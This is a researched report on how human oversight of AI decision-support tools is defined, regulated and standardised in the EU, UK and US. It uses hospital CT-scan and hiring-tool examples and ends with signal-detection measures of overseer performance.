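# Common standards for human oversight of AI decision support in high-stakes settings

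## What decision support, human oversight and a technical standard are

AI systems now advise people who make serious decisions about others. Doctors use them to read scans, managers to choose whom to interview, bank staff to assess borrowers, officials to allocate benefits and armed forces to select targets. The system produces a score, a ranking, a flag or a recommendation, and a person decides what to do with it. Lawmakers increasingly treat that person as a safeguard. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. It is less clear what overseeing a system involves, and standards bodies are now drafting documents on the subject. Whether a hospital and an employer could work to the same document depends on what "decision support", "oversight" and "standard" mean. This report uses all three terms more narrowly than people do in everyday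 speech.

### Decision support and automation

A decision-support system produces output that informs a decision a person formally makes. A fully automated system makes the decision itself, as when a lender's website refuses a credit application without an employee ever seeing it. The provider is the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

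*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes two such systems. One is a hospital tool that checks CT scans of the head for acute haemorrhage, or sudden bleeding. It highlights suspect regions and gives a probability that the patient is bleeding. A radiologist or emergency clinician reviews the flags, reads the images and makes the diagnosis, usually under time pressure. A missed bleed can delay treatment, and a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary intervention.

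The other tool scores job applicants. They record videos of themselves answering interview questions, software transcribes the answers, and a model trained on 1,000 earlier applicants scores each person's fit with the job from 0 to 100 per cent. Sorting by that score gives a ranking. A hiring manager decides whom to invite to an in-person interview and may ignore the score. Poor audio is known to make the transcription less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and the errors can lower applicants' scores.

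Whether either tool counts as decision support depends on where in the workflow a person makes a decision, and on whether that person really makes it. A hospital could let the CT tool sort incoming scans with hardly any human involvement. The hiring tool already automates the evaluation of applicants, leaving the manager to decide only whom to invite.

A German loan case shows that the person who formally makes a decision can have little influence on it. A bank refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA, a private credit agency, had sent it negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and for the erasure of entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets and said that its clients made the actual decisions. This was formally correct, since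 a bank employee had made the final decision, as Noguera points out in *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21*.

EU data protection law gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a credit score already counts as such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. Until then, companies had understood that having an employee at the last step kept them outside the rule. The Court relied on a finding by the German court that had referred the case, which was that banks refused loans to consumers with insufficient scores in almost all cases. The German court had also noted that, on any other reading, the agency that produced the score would not have to explain it, because it had decided nothing, and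 the bank could not explain it, because it lacked the information. Since the ruling depends on how heavily the lender relies on the score, the same software could in principle produce decisions for one bank and advice for another.

Under a 2014 reform, a scoring system in Poland's job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles based on 24 data points, and the profile determined what help they could apply for. The government introduced the system as an advisory tool, and clerks could refuse the result. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports early statistics showing that clerks overrode the system (set its output aside) in just under 1 case in 100. The recorded reasons suggest that this was because staff mostly lacked the time to consider cases in detail and feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision, rather than because the system was nearly always right.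 In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless for their daily work. Many offices relied on the computer's result alone, while others treated the profile as one part of a broader assessment.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, calls such arrangements "quasi-automation" in its paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Its example is a risk tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to classify people as at low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers still made the decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. The EDPS attributes this to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The Polish clerks seem to have had a different problem, since many of them had little faith in the system but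 followed it anyway. The two problems would look the same in a log of decisions. Where people rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS advises the deployer to presume automation and oversee the system as though it were acting on its own.

### Human oversight

Gaube and colleagues propose a working definition of human oversight that grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, and draws on computing, psychology, philosophy and law. They define oversight as a "deliberate human activity" that aims at "sufficiently mitigating" the risks that arise when an organisation uses an AI system for a particular task. This requires more than looking at an output before acting on it. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law indicates that they should. Technology may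 support this activity, which is often carried out through organisations that must meet regulatory and economic requirements. Oversight is effective to the extent that it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

The word *deliberate* excludes oversight that happens by chance. An organisation has to assign people to the role, train them for it and give the role a place in its structure. It is useful when a radiologist happens to notice an odd flag, but a hospital that relies on this has no oversight in this sense. The person assigned to the role is the overseer, who may also be the system's user. Gaube and colleagues treat overseer and user as roles, so a radiologist who diagnoses with the CT tool, overrules it on one patient and reports a pattern of errors to the developers fills both.

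Oversight is also often distributed, and the paper distinguishes at least three layers. Real-time oversight corrects single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects the report on the patient at hand. Systemic oversight improves the tool or the workflow over a longer period, for example when a designer notices that accuracy is drifting and retrains the model. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties, and a hospital's compliance officer might order retraining in response to patient reports. Some problems are visible from only one of these positions. A technician who compares scores across groups can see that second-language speakers receive lower scores on average, which no single interview can reveal. But dividing the work can also make it unclear who is responsible, and the paper found this risk between two formally designated overseers when it set out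 the roles for the hiring tool.

In this definition, to *monitor* a system is to observe it against a benchmark, such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm. A manager who reads fit scores without knowing what a wrong one would look like is doing little monitoring. The hiring example therefore includes a warning tool that tracks audio quality and the share of words transcribed incorrectly, which gives the manager a reason to distrust a particular score.

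To *intervene* can mean correcting an output, halting a process, flagging a case, or retraining or redesigning the system. It can also mean escalating a case or problem to someone with more expertise, authority or time. In the CT example, the radiologist changes a report, while the clinical lead can suspend the tool for the affected conditions and report the fault to the vendor. Intervening requires enough understanding to see that action is necessary and enough control to carry it out. The Polish clerks had that control formally, but not necessarily in practice.

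Effective oversight comes in three forms, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, the person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the system carries on as normal, so the overseer has to notice that an output is wrong and decide whether to override it. In synergy, the overseer corrects wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone, well enough that person and system together do better than either would separately. An overseer can fall short of synergy by intervening too much. For example, a radiologist who overrules a correct flag adds a risk that the tool had not created.

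Under the definition, risks have to fall "sufficiently". The definition does not specify how much that is for a haemorrhage tool or a hiring tool, so someone has to set the level for each use.

The EDPS defines human oversight differently, as the active involvement of at least one operator who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. Its paper concentrates on real-time oversight, which is the last chance to stop an output before it takes effect. Rules that covered only this work would apply to the hiring manager but not to the technician who compares scores between groups. The paper also distinguishes "meaningful" oversight, in which the operator can improve decisions and is not a mere formality, from "effective" oversight, which tangibly improves outcomes.

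### Technical standards and their neighbours

A technical standard is a document, not a level of quality. Electropedia's *standard* (2013), an entry in the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines it as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Recognised bodies include the IEC, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and, in Europe, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. A hospital's own protocol for its CT tool, however careful, is not a standard, because no recognised body has approved it and nobody outside the hospital had to agree to it.

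Standards differ in how much they bind those who adopt them. A user of a standard must meet its requirements to conform, but can depart from its guidance and still conform. Drafters conventionally mark requirements with "shall" and guidance with "should". The draft European standard on human oversight, part 3 of CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, contains both, whereas ISO/IEC's draft *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* offers guidance. An auditor can check a company against a requirement and report that the company failed, which is much harder to do with guidance.

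Standards also differ in scope. Horizontal standards, such as the European draft on oversight, apply across all fields of use. ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI, is also horizontal, and according to CEN/CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* it applies to any organisation "regardless of size, type and nature". Sector standards apply to one field. Aviation, for example, has its own standards for certifying software. Gaube and colleagues describe these as rigid, since they require formal verification, hazard analysis and extensive safety documentation, and can lengthen design timelines. A CT tool may fall under both a horizontal standard for AI and a sector standard for medical devices.

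Requirements can also be prescriptive, specifying a feature, or performance-based, specifying a result and leaving the means open. A prescriptive requirement might oblige the provider of the CT tool to display the haemorrhage probability next to the image. A performance requirement might be that radiologists working with the tool catch a stated share of the bleeds it misses. An inspector can verify the display by looking at the screen. Verifying the catch rate takes a test in which radiologists work under realistic conditions on scans whose true diagnosis the testers know, but the provider can use any display that achieves the rate. Under the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, public buyers should, where appropriate, specify performance and function rather than design.

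Principles, laws and guidelines address the same concerns as standards and are easy to confuse with them. A principle, such as "people should remain in control of AI", states a value without specifying what anyone has to do. A law creates duties that courts and authorities can enforce. Conformity with a standard is voluntary unless a law or a contract makes it compulsory, and trade law uses a separate term, "technical regulation", for mandatory product rules. Anyone can issue guidelines, including a regulator, a professional society or a company, without a consensus procedure. The EDPS paper is a guideline in this sense and expressly offers no legal interpretation.

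Harmonised standards in European law are voluntary but have legal effect. The European standards bodies write them at the request of the European Commission, which can cite a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal if it finds that the text reflects the law. A provider that follows a cited standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must assume its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise. Codes of practice, which the Commission also uses to help companies comply with the AI Act, are voluntary too but carry no such presumption. An existing international standard does not automatically qualify as a harmonised standard. The Commission requested a new standard on quality management because the aims and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 did not match those of the Act.

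A model benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, a developer might run the CT tool on a collection of head scans with confirmed diagnoses and count its correct and incorrect results. The score measures the tool's performance without the radiologist, and it doesn't oblige anyone to do anything. A standard could use a benchmark by naming it and setting a pass mark.

### What a common oversight standard might cover

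A standard on human oversight that applied across fields might cover five things. It could specify the oversight interface, the displays, alerts and controls through which an overseer monitors a system and intervenes. Risk tiers, classes of use ranked by possible harm, would determine how much oversight the CT tool and the hiring tool each need. The standard could also describe oversight patterns, which fix who reviews which outputs, when, and with what power. One pattern might send a scan to a second radiologist whenever the first disagrees with the tool. Escalation rules would set out what a hiring manager does with a score based on a garbled recording, who receives the case and how soon that person has to respond. Finally, the standard could cover fairness monitoring, the continuing measurement of whether outcomes or errors differ between groups, such as applicants who grew up speaking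 English and those who did not.

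## Principles, laws and draft standards on human oversight

Documents that call for people to be able to oversee AI systems differ widely in legal force and length. An intergovernmental recommendation covers this in a few words, the AI Act in an article, and a draft European standard in 29 pages. The longer texts settle points that the shorter ones leave open, but even the longest leaves much for the hospital or employer using the system to decide.

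### General principles and management frameworks

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence in May 2019. It calls on those who build and run AI systems to put safeguards in place, such as, in the original text, a "capacity for human determination". In May 2024 the members changed this to a capacity for "human agency and oversight" and added that mechanisms should exist to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. The Recommendation carries political weight but has no legal force. It calls for someone to be able to step in, but doesn't specify who that is at the hospital with the CT tool or what that person needs to know.

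A group of experts appointed by the European Commission went further in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in April 2019. Human agency and oversight is the first of its seven requirements, and the group described several ways to meet it. With a "human in the loop", a person can intervene in every decision cycle, but the group considered this neither possible nor desirable in many cases. A "human on the loop" can intervene during the system's design and monitors it in operation. A "human in command" oversees the system's overall activity, including its wider social effects, and decides whether and when to use it. In the CT example, the radiologist who reads every flagged scan is in the loop, and the managers who decide whether the hospital should use the tool on night shifts are in command.

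Under the guidelines, the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. A checklist at the end turns the requirements into questions for developers, such as whether the system has a stop button or a procedure for safely aborting an operation. But the organisation chooses its own oversight arrangement, answers the questions itself and faces no consequences for poor answers.

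The *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, is also voluntary, but it deals with how an organisation divides the work. Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. Under "govern", the organisation writes policies that define and separate the roles of people who work with AI systems and people who oversee them. Under "map", it documents its oversight processes, its operators' proficiency and the limits of what the system knows. Under "manage", it makes someone responsible for disengaging or deactivating a system that performs inconsistently with its intended use. A hospital that followed the framework would name in writing the clinical lead who can suspend the CT tool. It would still have to decide for itself how many missed bleeds justify suspending it, because NIST prescribes no level of acceptable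 risk.

ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard published in December 2023, makes similar processes auditable. An organisation that wants a certificate must assess its AI risks, choose measures to control them, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. It can omit controls listed in the standard's annex if it justifies each omission in writing. The accompanying guidance suggests human reviewers with the authority to override outputs. In a comparison with the AI Act, the British standards body BSI (2026) calls the standard's design and testing requirements "process-level" and its controls "selectable". Two certified employers could therefore oversee the same hiring tool in quite different ways. The certificate covers how an organisation manages AI, so an applicant could not infer from it that anyone checks the tool's scores.

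### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act makes human oversight a product requirement. The requirement applies to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, including many tools for hiring, lending and public benefits and some AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online text as of July 2026, has four general paragraphs and a fifth that requires two people to verify matches from certain biometric systems.

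Under paragraph 1, a provider must design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The system must therefore allow for oversight before it reaches the hospital, a point the principles left open. A provider cannot sell a tool that shows only its conclusion and leave the radiologists to work out how to supervise it. The paragraph does not define "effectively".

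The purpose of oversight under paragraph 2 is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from misuse the provider could reasonably foresee. For example, if managers are likely to reject everyone below a certain fit score without watching a recording, the provider of the hiring tool has to take that into account, even if it advises against the practice in its manual. Oversight is meant in particular to address risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. The paragraph does not specify how far the risk must be reduced, and neither does the definition by Gaube and colleagues.

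Paragraph 3 requires measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build measures into the system where this is technically feasible, identify measures suitable for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider of the CT tool might build in a control for rejecting a flag and specify that a second radiologist should read a sample of the scans that the tool marked as clear. Read literally, the paragraph allows a provider to rely entirely on measures for the deployer, at least where it can argue that building them in is not feasible.

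Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable the overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and address anomalies;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too heavily on its output, particularly where it gives information or recommendations for human decisions;
- interpret the output correctly;
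- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a halt in a safe state.

The paragraph concerns what overseers are able to do, so a provider can comply even if they do very little. The Polish job-centre clerks, for example, could refuse the system's result but rarely did. The item on automation bias is weaker still. It requires that overseers can remain aware of the bias, which a warning in a manual might achieve, but it does not require anyone to measure whether they over-rely on the system in practice. The paragraph also does not specify how much time an overseer should have for each case.

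Time and staffing are largely up to the deployer, which remains free to organise its own staff. Article 26 requires it to follow the provider's instructions for use, which describe the oversight measures, and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a commentary from the German association for electrical engineering, summarises the division as design and information duties for providers and operational duties for deployers. But the provider's design may not match the deployer's staffing. Suppose the provider of the CT tool assumes that a radiologist will spend two minutes on each flagged scan, and the hospital's rota allows 30 seconds. The oversight may fail even though the provider has designed a system that people can oversee and the hospital has assigned a competent person. A regulator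 could argue that the radiologist lacked the "necessary support", but the Act gives no figure to check the rota against.

### What the draft standards contain

The European committees CEN and CENELEC are drafting a standard to add detail to Article 14. Their joint AI committee first planned to cover logging, transparency and oversight in one document, and the human oversight guideline from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), still refers to that plan. AESIA offers its own recommendations for use until the harmonised standards are ready. Oversight now has its own document, prEN 18229-3 ("pr" marks a draft). The German standards body DIN published the English version of the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. DIN sells the full text, but the table of contents is free.

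The draft is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, according to the scope reproduced in BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*. A hospital that buys the CT tool is therefore not its main audience, although the draft covers what the provider should specify for the hospital. The headings in the CEN/CENELEC table of contents correspond by subject to Article 14 roughly as follows.

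| Article 14 | Subject | Headings in prEN 18229-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs 2 and 3 | Risk and proportionate measures | Identification of risk scenarios; reaction timeframe; selection and documentation of measures |
| Paragraph 3(b) | Measures for the deployer | Conditions for deployer-implemented measures; limitations on residual risk; notifications |
| Paragraph 4(a) | Understanding and monitoring | Retrospective review; alert-triggered intervention; continuous monitoring |
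| Paragraph 4(b) | Automation bias | Awareness of automation bias; testing for automation bias |
| Paragraph 4(c) | Interpreting the output | Output interpretation support; training material |
| Paragraph 4(d) | Setting the output aside | Disregard; override; reverse |
| Paragraph 4(e) | Stopping the system | Safe state transition |

Several of these headings concern matters that the Act does not mention. One is the reaction timeframe, which depends on how quickly harm follows from a wrong output. If the CT tool misses a bleed, a review at the end of the month comes too late for the patient, though it may still show that the tool performs badly on scans from one machine. The draft's three categories of measure also differ in timing. In retrospective review, a person checks what the system has already done. An alert prompts a person to intervene, and continuous monitoring means that someone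 keeps watching. The 2019 expert group classified oversight by the person's position relative to the system, whereas the draft classifies it by when the person acts, which is easier to match to a particular harm. Another clause covers cases in which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, and another covers "overload and conflict".

The clause on deployers' measures could also narrow the discretion that paragraph 3 allows. The clause sets conditions for leaving a measure to the deployer and includes a heading on limits to residual risk, the risk that remains after the measures are in place. If those limits are strict, the provider of a hiring tool could not deal with a serious known fault just by telling managers to be careful.

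The Act requires awareness of automation bias, and the draft adds testing. This is potentially the draft's most important addition, because a test can show that a warning has failed. Its practical effect will depend on who runs the test, what kind of overseer takes part, and what result counts as a failure, details that a heading cannot provide. The two clauses on automation bias together take up less than a page, while the requirements for remote biometric identification run from page 24 to page 26.

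The draft deals unevenly with the five subjects that a common standard might cover. Its three categories of measure are a start on oversight patterns, and its clauses on interpreting, overriding and stopping cover much of what an interface has to allow. It has no heading for risk tiers, escalation or fairness monitoring, although the Act itself sorts systems by risk and other standards in the European programme may deal with fairness. The headings include no rule, for example, on what a hiring manager should do with a garbled recording.

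The international counterpart is ISO/IEC 42105, which offers guidance only. ISO/IEC opened a 12-week ballot on the draft on 24 November 2025, and DIN accepted comments on it until 16 February 2026. The public catalogues still list it as a draft. It is for all types of organisation and covers the whole life of a system, so it is meant for the hospital as well as the company that built the CT tool. It also extends an earlier ISO/IEC specification on the controllability of AI systems. The European draft sets requirements, mostly for providers, while the international one gives advice to everyone, so an auditor would have little basis in either for failing a deployer.

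Two further drafts cover logging, which much oversight after the event depends on. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and the CEN/CENELEC draft prEN 18229-1 specifies which events to record and how. It covers events that help to analyse hazardous situations, may indicate a substantial modification of the system, or help the deployer to monitor its operation. The draft went out for enquiry in May 2026 and, like the oversight draft, contains requirements and guidance, mainly for providers. It cites ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI logging, as a normative reference, so some or all of the cited text becomes a requirement for anyone who claims conformity with the European standard.

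*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached the final-draft stage, the last before publication. Smith, who writes about AI standards, describes a deliberate division of labour under a 1991 agreement between ISO and CEN, in which the international text provides the technical specification and the European text ties it to the AI Act.

The headings in the logging draft mention the people involved in a review only for remote biometric identification. No heading elsewhere refers to what the overseer did with an output, although overrides might count as events that help a deployer monitor the system. Records of overrides matter a great deal for decision support. Someone had recorded when the Polish clerks overrode their system, so AlgorithmWatch could report how rarely they did. If the CT tool logged its flags but not the radiologist's response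 to them, the hospital could not tell whether its staff were correcting the tool or only confirming its flags.

### Legal effect and timetable

None of these drafts gives a presumption of conformity until it is finished and the European Commission has cited it in the Official Journal. The Commission's request to the standards bodies extends the presumption to "parts thereof", so a provider could follow part of a standard and gain the presumption for the corresponding part of the law. An annex to each draft matches its clauses to the Act's requirements. If prEN 18229-3 eventually covers all of Article 14, the provider of the hiring tool can follow it instead of working out alone what "effectively overseen" means. A provider may take another route, but it must then show for itself that its system meets the requirements.

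CEN and CENELEC have missed two deadlines for the standards, according to the European Parliament Research briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. After they missed it, the Commission revised the request in June 2025 and moved the deadline to August 2025.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures, aiming to have the standards available by the end of 2026. Normally, a draft goes out for public enquiry, the committee works through the comments, and national members hold a formal vote on the result. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two changes. A small group of experts already active in the work would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a standard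 with a positive enquiry result could skip the formal vote. In that case the committee would address the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard.

This makes the first draft especially important. If the shortcut applies to prEN 18229-3, a flaw that a radiologists' association pointed out in September 2026 could still enter the published standard and acquire legal effect, and be corrected only in the second edition. CEN and CENELEC answer that the enquiry remains open to all stakeholders and that the measures are temporary. The European Ombudsman's notice *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records a request of 27 November for more openness in the process.

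EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to be completed. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* dates its approval to June 2026. According to the tracking service Digital Policy Alert, it became the first harmonised standard under the AI Act when the Commission's decision citing it took effect on 14 October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that it contains requirements and guidance for organisations that provide AI systems in any sector. A provider's quality system must address human oversight, among other matters. But the standard implements Article 17 of the Act, which concerns how a provider runs its organisation, and cannot replace a standard on the design requirements in Article 14.

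EN 18286 went from public enquiry to citation in about a year. At the same pace, prEN 18229-3 would gain legal effect in the summer of 2027.

This would have been too late under the original timetable, since most high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to its preamble, this was because the standards were delayed and national authorities were slow to be set up. Article 14 and the deployers' duties in Article 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as the hiring tool, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, which is likely to include the CT tool. The Parliament's research service gives the adoption date as 29 May 2026, but the text in the Official Journal is dated 8 July 2026.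 The regulation was published there on 24 July and entered into force three days later.

The Omnibus left the wording of Article 14 alone, but it could affect the article's reach in several ways:

- **Equivalent product law.** The Commission can limit the application of individual requirements, including those in Article 14, where the law on a product already protects people at least as well. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. The CT tool might then follow medical-device law on some points of oversight, while the hiring tool followed the AI Act on all of them.
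- **Older systems.** A type of system that is lawfully on the market before its date of application can stay there without meeting the new duties as long as its design does not change significantly. The preamble makes clear that this covers later units of the same model. An employer could still buy an older hiring tool in 2028 that its provider had never adapted to Article 14.
- **Staff knowledge.** The Act had obliged providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They now have to take measures to *support* that understanding and need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. The separate rule that an assigned overseer must be competent remains, but it applies only from the later dates.

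### "Meaningful human involvement" in data protection law

Until December 2027, the main European rule on human involvement in automated recommendations comes from data protection law. It concerns whether a person took enough part in a particular decision for it not to count as "solely" automated, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act concerns whether a system allows oversight.

In guidelines revised in February 2018, the EU's data protection regulators said that an organisation cannot escape the rule by fabricating human involvement. The oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The person who carries it out must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If the involvement falls short, the organisation may make the decision only where a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person concerned has given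 explicit consent, and even then it must provide safeguards.

In the SCHUFA ruling, the Court looked at how closely the banks' decisions followed the scores, whereas the regulators had concentrated on the reviewer's powers and conduct. These two kinds of evidence can conflict. A hiring manager might have full authority, study every application carefully and still agree with an accurate tool nearly every time. High agreement is therefore a reason to look more closely at how the manager works, but it does not by itself prove that the manager's involvement was not meaningful.

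The UK put the test into statute with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Whoever applies the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act does not define "meaningful" further, but it lets ministers specify by regulation which kinds of involvement qualify.

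Failing the test also has milder consequences than in the EU. British organisations may generally automate significant decisions, though restrictions are tighter when they use sensitive data such as health records. They must inform the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A British lender whose staff merely confirm a score would owe the applicant these safeguards, whereas a German lender would first have to show that it was allowed to decide this way.

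The UK has no equivalent of Article 14 governing system design. On 14 September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reported that the country needed an AI bill to protect human rights. Privacy International, a campaign group that gave evidence to the committee, notes in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the government's deadline for replying has since passed without any commitments.

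The United States has no general federal law that requires human oversight of AI decision support, and the NIST framework is voluntary. In April 2025 the White House budget office instructed federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI to ensure human oversight and accountability, test the systems before deployment and train operators, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive these practices. Rules for private companies vary by state, and a presidential order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.

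California's privacy regulator has written one of the more precise tests of human involvement. Its regulations apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A manager who sorted applicants by fit score and invited the top ten without opening a recording would not meet the second condition. The employer would then have to notify applicants before using the tool and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions, including hiring, have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

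## What makes oversight effective

Article 14 of the AI Act and the Californian test both list things that an overseer must be able to do, such as interpret an output or change a decision. An overseer who can do all of them may still fail to prevent harm, for example because they are tired, poorly informed or uninterested in the job. Philosophers and psychologists have tried to describe what else effective oversight requires. Experiments have measured how often people accept wrong advice that they are free to reject.

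### Four conditions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. To avert a risk reliably, a person needs causal power (some available action would avert it), epistemic access (they know enough about the situation, including the risk and the action), self-control (they are able to carry out the action) and fitting intentions (they want to carry it out). On this account, an overseer is effective if and only if all four conditions hold, and each can fail while the others hold.

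Suppose a hiring manager notices that a recording is garbled, realises that the applicant's score is worthless and wants to correct it. The software lets her mark the score as wrong, but she lacks causal power because the company still sends out invitations from the original ranking. Sterz and colleagues call a control like hers a "pseudo-option", as is a stop button that doesn't work. How much power an overseer needs depends on the task. A factory robot may need a stop button, whereas for a tool that assesses university applications it may be enough to disregard the output and report problems to the provider.

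Now suppose the manager can invite anyone she likes, has plenty of time and wants to be fair, but her screen shows only the scores. She can't tell that the transcription software fails on certain accents, so she lacks epistemic access. She could have it without understanding the whole system. Knowing that poor audio lowers scores, and which recordings have poor audio, might be enough.

Self-control is harder to separate from the other conditions. A radiologist who has confirmed several hundred of the CT tool's results in a row might see a bleed that the tool has missed, decide to correct the report, and click "confirm" out of habit. She would have the power, the knowledge and the intention to correct it, but fail to follow through. The paper's own example is a person who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that anyone's mind would wander. This example is less clear because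 a person whose mind wanders also stops knowing what the vehicles are doing. Sterz and colleagues accept that the conditions overlap in this way.

An overseer of a university admissions tool lacks fitting intentions if, for example, they are racist and deliberately override outputs that rank people of colour highly. Ordinary incentives can also interfere. A manager who must invite only the best candidates may also have to correct unfair scores, which may mean inviting people who look less suitable on paper. An overseer who has to file a report after every override may let a doubtful output pass to avoid the paperwork.

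The Polish job-centre clerks, who rarely overrode their profiling system, probably had causal power in this sense, because Sterz and colleagues count an option as real even if it is unattractive. A better override button would not have fixed their lack of time, which limited what they could find out about each case, or their fear of repercussions, which gave them a reason not to act on what they found.

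Causal power, epistemic access and self-control are also the paper's conditions for moral responsibility. If an employer withholds the information a manager needs, it loses an effective overseer and can't fairly blame her for the errors she misses. According to the paper, these conditions shouldn't be applied directly to legal liability, which works differently in different areas of law.

The conditions help diagnose a failure, but they do not establish how well an overseer performs. The paper requires "sufficient" knowledge and causal power, and deliberately does not specify how much is sufficient. A hospital could reasonably believe that its radiologists meet all four conditions and still not know whether they correct more of the tool's results than they make worse.

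### Handover, error detection and synergy

Handover is the least demanding of the three grades of effectiveness that Gaube and colleagues distinguish. If a patient has moved during a scan and the CT tool reports that it cannot read the image, a radiologist takes over. She needs to know which patient is affected, how urgent the case is and what the tool has already checked, but she doesn't have to discover the problem herself.

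Detecting an error is harder than handling a failure the tool reports, because the tool gives no warning. It might mark a scan as clear with high confidence when the patient is bleeding. Successful oversight then depends on whether anyone could detect the error from the available information, whether the radiologist reading the scan can, and whether she can do something useful about it. A department that handles every reported failure well may still be poor at finding confident mistakes, so a test of how it handles reported failures is not evidence that it can detect errors.

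Synergy, the highest grade, requires the person and the tool together to outperform either one alone. Suppose the tool alone misdiagnoses 20 patients in 1,000, the radiologist alone misdiagnoses 15, and the two together misdiagnose 17. The radiologist has improved on the tool, but patients would be better off if she worked without it. Synergy concerns the pair's combined performance, but testing whether real pairs reach it uses the same counts that measure monitoring.

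### Monitoring as signal detection

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, as do Langer, Baum and Schlicker in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (2024). Signal detection theory describes how well an observer distinguishes a signal from noise. Here the signal is a wrong output, and the overseer overrides or accepts each output. Suppose a tool produces 1,000 outputs, 20 of them wrong, and the overseer overrides 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. The overseer then overrides 16 wrong outputs and 98 right ones.

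| | Overseer overrides | Overseer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Output is wrong (20) | 16 hits | 4 misses |
| Output is right (980) | 98 false alarms | 882 correct acceptances |

The hit rate H is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer overrides, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of right outputs that she overrides. *Sensitivity* is her ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones. Her *criterion* is how much evidence she requires before she overrides. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing people who work with AI, gives the standard formulas:

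d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For this overseer, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.1) is −1.28, so her sensitivity d′ is 2.12 and her criterion c is 0.22. A d′ of zero would mean she could not tell right outputs from wrong ones. Her positive c means she leans slightly towards accepting outputs.

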